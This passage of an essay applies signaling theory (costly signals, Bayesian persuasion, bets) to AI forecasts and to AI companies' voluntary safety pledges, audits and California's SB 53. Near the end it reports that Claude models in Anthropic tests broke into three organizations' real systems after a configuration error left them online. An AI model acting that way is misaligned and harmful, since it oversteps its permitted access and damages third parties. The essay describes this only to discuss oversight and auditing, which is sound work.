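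Unraveling fails when proof costs sellers more than they gain from it, or when honest sellers may have none. If only half of the good sellers in the example have a report, buyers can't tell the others from bad sellers, and sales drop to 15 percent. Where buyers start out more optimistic, bad sellers gain instead, because they can pass for good sellers without reports. Unraveling also fails when buyers don't draw the right conclusion from silence. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found in laboratory experiments that receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information, so senders with poor results gained by saying nothing.

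A seller without proof may be able to send a costly signal, an act that would cost an insincere speaker too much. If a sale brings either seller 10, and a warranty would cost a good seller 2 in repairs and a bad seller 12, only the good seller offers one. He keeps 8, whereas the bad seller would lose 2. The buyer learns as much as she would from proof, and the good seller bears the expense. The warranty separates the sellers because it would cost the bad one more. If both had to spend 9 on advertising instead, both would still gain 1 from being believed, and the buyer could infer nothing from the advertisement.

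The seller does best with Bayesian persuasion, in which he commits in advance to a rule for what he will reveal. Before learning the quality, he hires a laboratory to run a test that passes every good product and 3/7 of the bad ones. The product passes 60 percent of the time, and half of the products that pass are good, so the buyer is just willing to buy. No test could sell more, because her estimate of the chance that the product is good must average 0.3 across the test results, so it can reach 0.5 at most 60 percent of the time. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow used the same numbers in an example about a prosecutor and a judge when they introduced this model in 2011.

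The buyer gains nothing from this test. A stricter one that failed every bad product would give her 3 on average and halve the seller's income. The seller benefits from the test only if he can't change the result. If he could turn a fail into a pass, he always would, and a pass would mean no more than "it's good" does under cheap talk. Wolitzky remarks that this assumption, called commitment, is often inappropriate.

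### Credibility at no cost

Sometimes changing the question is enough to make an answer credible. A seller of two goods, for example, can credibly say which is better. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, the value of each good to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The chance that she buys a good therefore equals its expected value, which is 1/2 for a good she knows nothing else about and 2/3 for the better of the two.

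Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that informative talk of this kind is possible quite generally when the facts have at least two dimensions and what the seller wants does not depend on them. They find a comparison in which either answer serves the seller equally well, so he has no reason to lie, though he has no reason to tell the truth either. If the buyer knows that the seller earns more on one good, she can discount praise for that good until the two answers are equally profitable again. She cannot do this when the seller's preference is private, which is why Wolitzky doubts such equilibria.

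A buyer can also consult two advisers. If both report on the same fact, she can compare their answers and threaten to do something both would hate if the answers differ. In theory this can keep them honest, but an innocent mistake by either one would trigger the punishment. Marco Battaglini found a more robust method in 2002. Suppose a factory owner must choose the size of a machine and the length of its maintenance contract. The manufacturer wants her to buy too large a machine, and the service company wants her to sign too long a contract. She asks the manufacturer how much maintenance she needs and the service company how large the machine should be. Neither has a stake in its own answer, so she can learn both facts exactly. The method can also work when each adviser is biased on both questions, as long as their biases don't point in the same or exactly opposite directions.

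Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi objected that this works only if every combination of answers is possible. If the owner has a fixed budget, the manufacturer gains by understating the need for maintenance, because that leaves more money for a larger machine. They proved that such limits can rule out full revelation in any equilibrium that survives small mistakes. As Wolitzky notes, theorists have done little work on the more realistic case in which two advisers reveal part of the truth. Battaglini's advisers are indifferent about their answers, so private preferences could also undermine his result.

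Addressing more than one audience can also make a statement more credible. A company may want investors to overestimate its profits and its workers' union to underestimate them. Neither would trust what the company said in private, but a public statement reaches both, so exaggerating profits to impress investors would weaken the company's position with the union, and understating them would put off investors.

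Even chance can make talk more informative. In the Crawford–Sobel model with b = 0.1, the best equilibrium has two intervals, divided at 0.3. In Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's version, the sender first reveals only whether the state is above 0.2. If it is, a lottery gives the sender a 5/9 chance to add whether it is above 0.4. A sender who says it is above 0.2 therefore risks being placed in the wide interval from 0.2 to 1, which removes the temptation to exaggerate at the start. This cuts the receiver's average loss only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The parties can run the lottery by talk alone if each names a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment and they use the last two digits of the sum.

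### Bets

A warranty is a bet on the product by someone who knows it well. People can bet on any checkable claim in the same way. Someone who stakes s to win w, and believes the claim with probability p, expects to win pw and lose (1 − p)s. The bet is worth taking only if p is at least s/(s + w). For example, staking $300 to win $100 makes sense only for someone who is at least 75 percent sure.

The economist Alex Tabarrok defended betting as "a tax on bullshit" in 2012, after the forecaster Nate Silver drew criticism for offering a television host a $1,000 bet on the presidential election. The economist Bryan Caplan, who keeps a public record of his own bets, argues that people who exaggerate freely in conversation become careful when asked to bet. Agreeing on a bet's terms also forces both sides to say exactly what they are predicting.

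A bet is weaker evidence of belief than the formula suggests. When the stakes are small, the attention may be worth more to the bettor than the money. Large stakes can deter even people who believe the claim. A person with $1,000 whose satisfaction from money grows with its logarithm, a common assumption in economics, needs to be 63 percent sure of winning before staking $500 at even odds, so a refusal does not prove disbelief. Some people also bet as insurance. For example, someone who owns shares in AI companies might bet on slow progress to offset a loss on the shares, without thinking slow progress likely. The two sides may also disagree about who won.

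Caplan's best-known bet is with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in early 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. The optimist has to pay first because the pessimist could not collect after the end of the world.

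For Yudkowsky, the bet looks like a loan. Doubling $100 over 13 years means paying about 5.5 percent interest a year after inflation, and Caplan regards the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below that figure. Anyone who would otherwise borrow at more than 5.5 percent should accept even if he thinks doom is impossible. Someone who can borrow or save at 2 percent should accept only if he puts the chance of doom at 35 percent or more. An observer who doesn't know Yudkowsky's finances can't tell which case applies. Yudkowsky had another motive, at least in jest. He asked Caplan to announce that the bet was an attempt to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world.

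Greg Colbourn later took $250 from Caplan and agreed to repay an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same date as in the earlier bet, as Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Doubling the money in less time implies a higher interest rate, which would be about 15 percent a year with five years left. Colbourn's bet is therefore somewhat better evidence of belief.

Bets about AI's abilities, unlike bets on the apocalypse, can be collected whoever wins. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt gave Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, odds of three to one against AI independently writing number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by 2030. Besiroglu staked $250. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, records that Litt would also be the judge, an obvious conflict of interest. Yet Litt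 conceded in August 2026, before any such paper had appeared. He told Be Giant, in *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, that he expected one very soon. His admission is credible because he lost both money and a public argument by making it.

A larger bet, also from August 2026, has much more precise terms. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one partner. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The terms name the official data series, exclude rebounds from recessions and count only humans as people. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even in dollars if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. But they would collect in a boom,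 when an extra dollar probably matters less, so someone betting for personal gain should want a chance above 20 percent. Nobody has put the money in escrow, so payment depends on reputation.

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on a much looser test in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a film to making Nobel-caliber discoveries. Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if AI cannot do eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus donates $2,000 to one of Brundage's choice if it can. Judging by the stakes alone, Brundage should be at least 91 percent confident of winning, while Marcus needs only a 9 percent chance. But both have pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so losing changes only who picks the charity, and the bet mostly puts their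 reputations at risk.

The bet remains open in December 2026. On September 2, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero", but he is a party to the bet and the evidence has since changed. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the community around the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof.

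To reach eight tasks, AI must complete at least two of the four hardest. The proof is relevant to two of those: making major discoveries with little or no human help, and translating written proofs into a form that computers can check. For the first, the judges would have to decide how much of the work was Alpöge's, and the second requires success on all 20 papers. The other two tasks are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays worthy of an Oscar, which the judges would have to assess mostly by taste.

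## Are AI safety pledges cheap talk?

AI companies have promised to test their models, guard them against theft and hold back dangerous ones. Critics often call these promises cheap talk. Strictly, a promise is cheap talk only if it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and leaves outsiders no way to check it, and many AI pledges meet only some of these conditions.

Hardly any AI safety pledges are self-signaling, because a company wants regulators, customers and recruits to believe in its good intentions whatever it really intends. A pledge can still be self-committing if the company would lose something by disappointing the people who believed it. For example, a hospital that chose a model because of its developer's promises might switch to a competitor if the developer broke them.

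### Vague aims and checkable promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) mixes very different kinds of promise. In one, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children. It is hard to think of conduct that would clearly break this promise, so it rules out almost nothing, whereas even the vague messages in the Crawford–Sobel model rule out some possibilities.

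The companies also promised to publish a report on each major new model, covering its safety tests and limitations, and to reward outsiders who find flaws. Anyone can see whether a report or a reward program exists, although a company may leave an awkward result out of its report. The promise to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is concrete but hard to check. A thief who copies the weights can run the model. The companies said they would limit access to staff who need it, but outsiders cannot observe whether they do.

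Another gap, according to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, was that the companies promised red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, but did not explain how the results would affect the decision to release it. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

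Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks defining the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from Paris by the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. The second promise would matter far more, but each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it.

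### What sixteen companies disclosed

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. The team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest.

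The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest, with 13 percent. Securing model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 companies received no points for it.

These scores measure public disclosure, not conduct. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with excellent security may keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. A company's silence is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than a seller's silence about quality. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had publicly given a satisfactory answer to each of their three questions about weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without added risk.

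Some scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent for labeling AI-generated images and sound, but many earned full marks because they made no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledges. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group under 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. To isolate the effect of signing, researchers would need to compare the signatories with similar companies that did not sign, or with their own earlier conduct.

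### When keeping a promise becomes expensive

A company can publish a report at little cost, but it could lose its place in the market if it halts work on its best model. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. It replaced those commitments with public safety goals and regular reports on risk, and it separately listed the measures it thought the whole industry should take.

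Wildeford had described the underlying problem a year earlier as a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that cuts corners on safety can overtake those that don't. A promise to pause is not self-committing in that game. If the companies would all rather pause together than race, their situation is closer to a Stag Hunt, and a promise to pause if the others do could be worth keeping. Aumann's objection to such promises would still apply, so the companies would need some way to check on each other.

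Critics doubt that competition excuses the change. On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. A Tech Trenches blog post, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, notes that the commitment existed when Anthropic was worth $183 billion and was gone by the time it was worth $380 billion. The blogger concedes that this sequence cannot prove a motive. The valuations do suggest that a pause would have cost Anthropic much more by 2026.

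Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is better than breaking it in secret because listeners know they can no longer rely on the old promise. But people wanted a commitment to pause for the moment when pausing would hurt the company, and it gives them little assurance if the company can withdraw it then. Earlier, in 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and geopolitics. It had made that promise after employees protested against its military work.

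Wildeford still defends voluntary pledges as a first step. They let companies try out safety practices before legislators, who may not yet know what works, require them. Airlines adopted many safety standards voluntarily before American regulators built on them. Pledges can also gain legal force indirectly. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often ask what others in the industry do, so a practice that began as a pledge can count against a company that didn't follow it, even if that company never made the pledge.

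Written pledges also give critics something to cite when a company changes its policy, as Anthropic did. A rival that had never offered to pause could not have faced the same complaint, so cautious executives have a reason to promise less. Wildeford accepts that this accountability works only if governments and the public pay attention, and that AI may advance too fast for custom to become law at its usual slow pace.

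### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examines how governments and AI companies could make their intentions believable. It distinguishes four kinds of costly signal: tying hands and sunk costs, which the political scientist James Fearon described in 1997, and installment and reducible costs, which Kai Quek added later. The table's examples of states come from Fearon, Quek, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI. The company examples are adapted from CSET's.

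| Kind of cost | When the signaler pays | Example of a state | Example of a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Vowing in public to respect other countries' sovereignty | Committing in public to test its models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base in another country | Paying to keep track of how it uses its AI chips |
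| Reducible costs | At once, but later conduct can offset them | Building bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it fights | Investing in models whose workings people can understand |

Unlike tying hands and reducible costs, sunk and installment costs don't change what the signaler will later want to do, so they work only if an insincere signaler would be unwilling to bear them. Patell and Guest argue that this condition fails when the gain from deception is very large. Suppose a government expects AI to give it overwhelming power and fears that its rivals will attack first. If it plans to use that power against them, it has even more to gain from reassuring them than a peaceful government does, so it would bear any sunk cost that a peaceful government would. Likewise, a company that plans to cut corners may value regulators' trust as much as a careful company does, and spend as much on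 safety research to get it.

Public vows give a government something to lose, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that had become far stronger than them. Patell and Guest's suggestions include having the government place assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke its promise (a "reducible cost"). They call private diplomatic assurances a standard case of cheap talk, but think such assurances may help when rivals are unsure of a government's intentions and need only modest reassurance.

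*Decoding Intentions* also compared two AI companies' decisions about releasing their models. OpenAI published a detailed account of the risks of its GPT-4 model in March 2023, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had drowned out this signal by setting off a rush among competitors. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner regarded the delay as an installment cost that showed Anthropic was willing to avoid such a rush.

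Outsiders could see that Anthropic had waited, but not why. A young company might also delay a product because it is short of computing power or hopes to attract customers by looking careful. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may count costs differently from governments.

The comparison caused trouble because Toner sat on OpenAI's board. In an email quoted by Futurism, Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained that the paper had put the company at risk during a federal investigation, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Cheap-talk theory supports that claim, since the criticism ran against Toner's apparent interest. Toner later alleged that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board. According to Fortune (2024), she said that the four directors who dismissed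 him in November 2023 had concluded, after years of such behavior, that they could not believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

Even a deliberate and expensive signal may fail to persuade. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek ran three experiments in which some players had strong reasons to stand firm in a dispute and could pay to show it. These players were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts, but their opponents did not back down in the way the payers had expected.

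Calls for regulation can also look self-interested. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits to AI development. A company that fears catastrophe and one that only wants less competition might make the same request.

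### Audits and legal penalties

A law can make safety promises more credible without dictating what companies promise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. As enacted, it requires developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model of this kind, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law forbids them to make materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

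Under these rules, a false claim of compliance can now cost a company money, but the maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. If the state had an even chance of discovering a violation, the fine would deter only violations worth less than $500,000 to the company. Developers can also weaken their frameworks without being fined, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

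Older laws may also apply. Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies could turn their voluntary safety statements into evidence under consumer-protection law. Companies could then face penalties for pledges that misled customers.

A company may also make a false statement in good faith. Brinsa describes tests in which Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, the machines were online, and three models broke into the real systems of three organizations. The first incidents happened in April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its records. A fine for lying would not have prevented this, but an auditor who tested the machines might have.

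The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and several technology executives signed on September 29, 2026, includes outside audits. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the one-page text, which called for four layers of safety controls but set no penalties and no timetable. The heads of companies bound by the accord thus helped to write it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump on how it would work: "They're going to be policing each other." Competitors have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they also share an interest in keeping regulation light.

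The timetable came on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls should stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", as they did in Anthropic's tests. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, a promise that would be hard to break because it commits them only to trying.

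From January 1, outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is, which makes this pledge easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments. Learning what the auditors find may be harder, because the timetable sets no date for finishing the audits or publishing the findings. A company that controls its audit can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, and without a firm publication date it can always say that the work isn't finished.

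Each company still decides whether to take part, how strict its standards are, and how to respond to what the auditor finds. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but did not sign it. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. For now, if a signatory misses a deadline and admits it, the only penalty under the accord is damage to its reputation.
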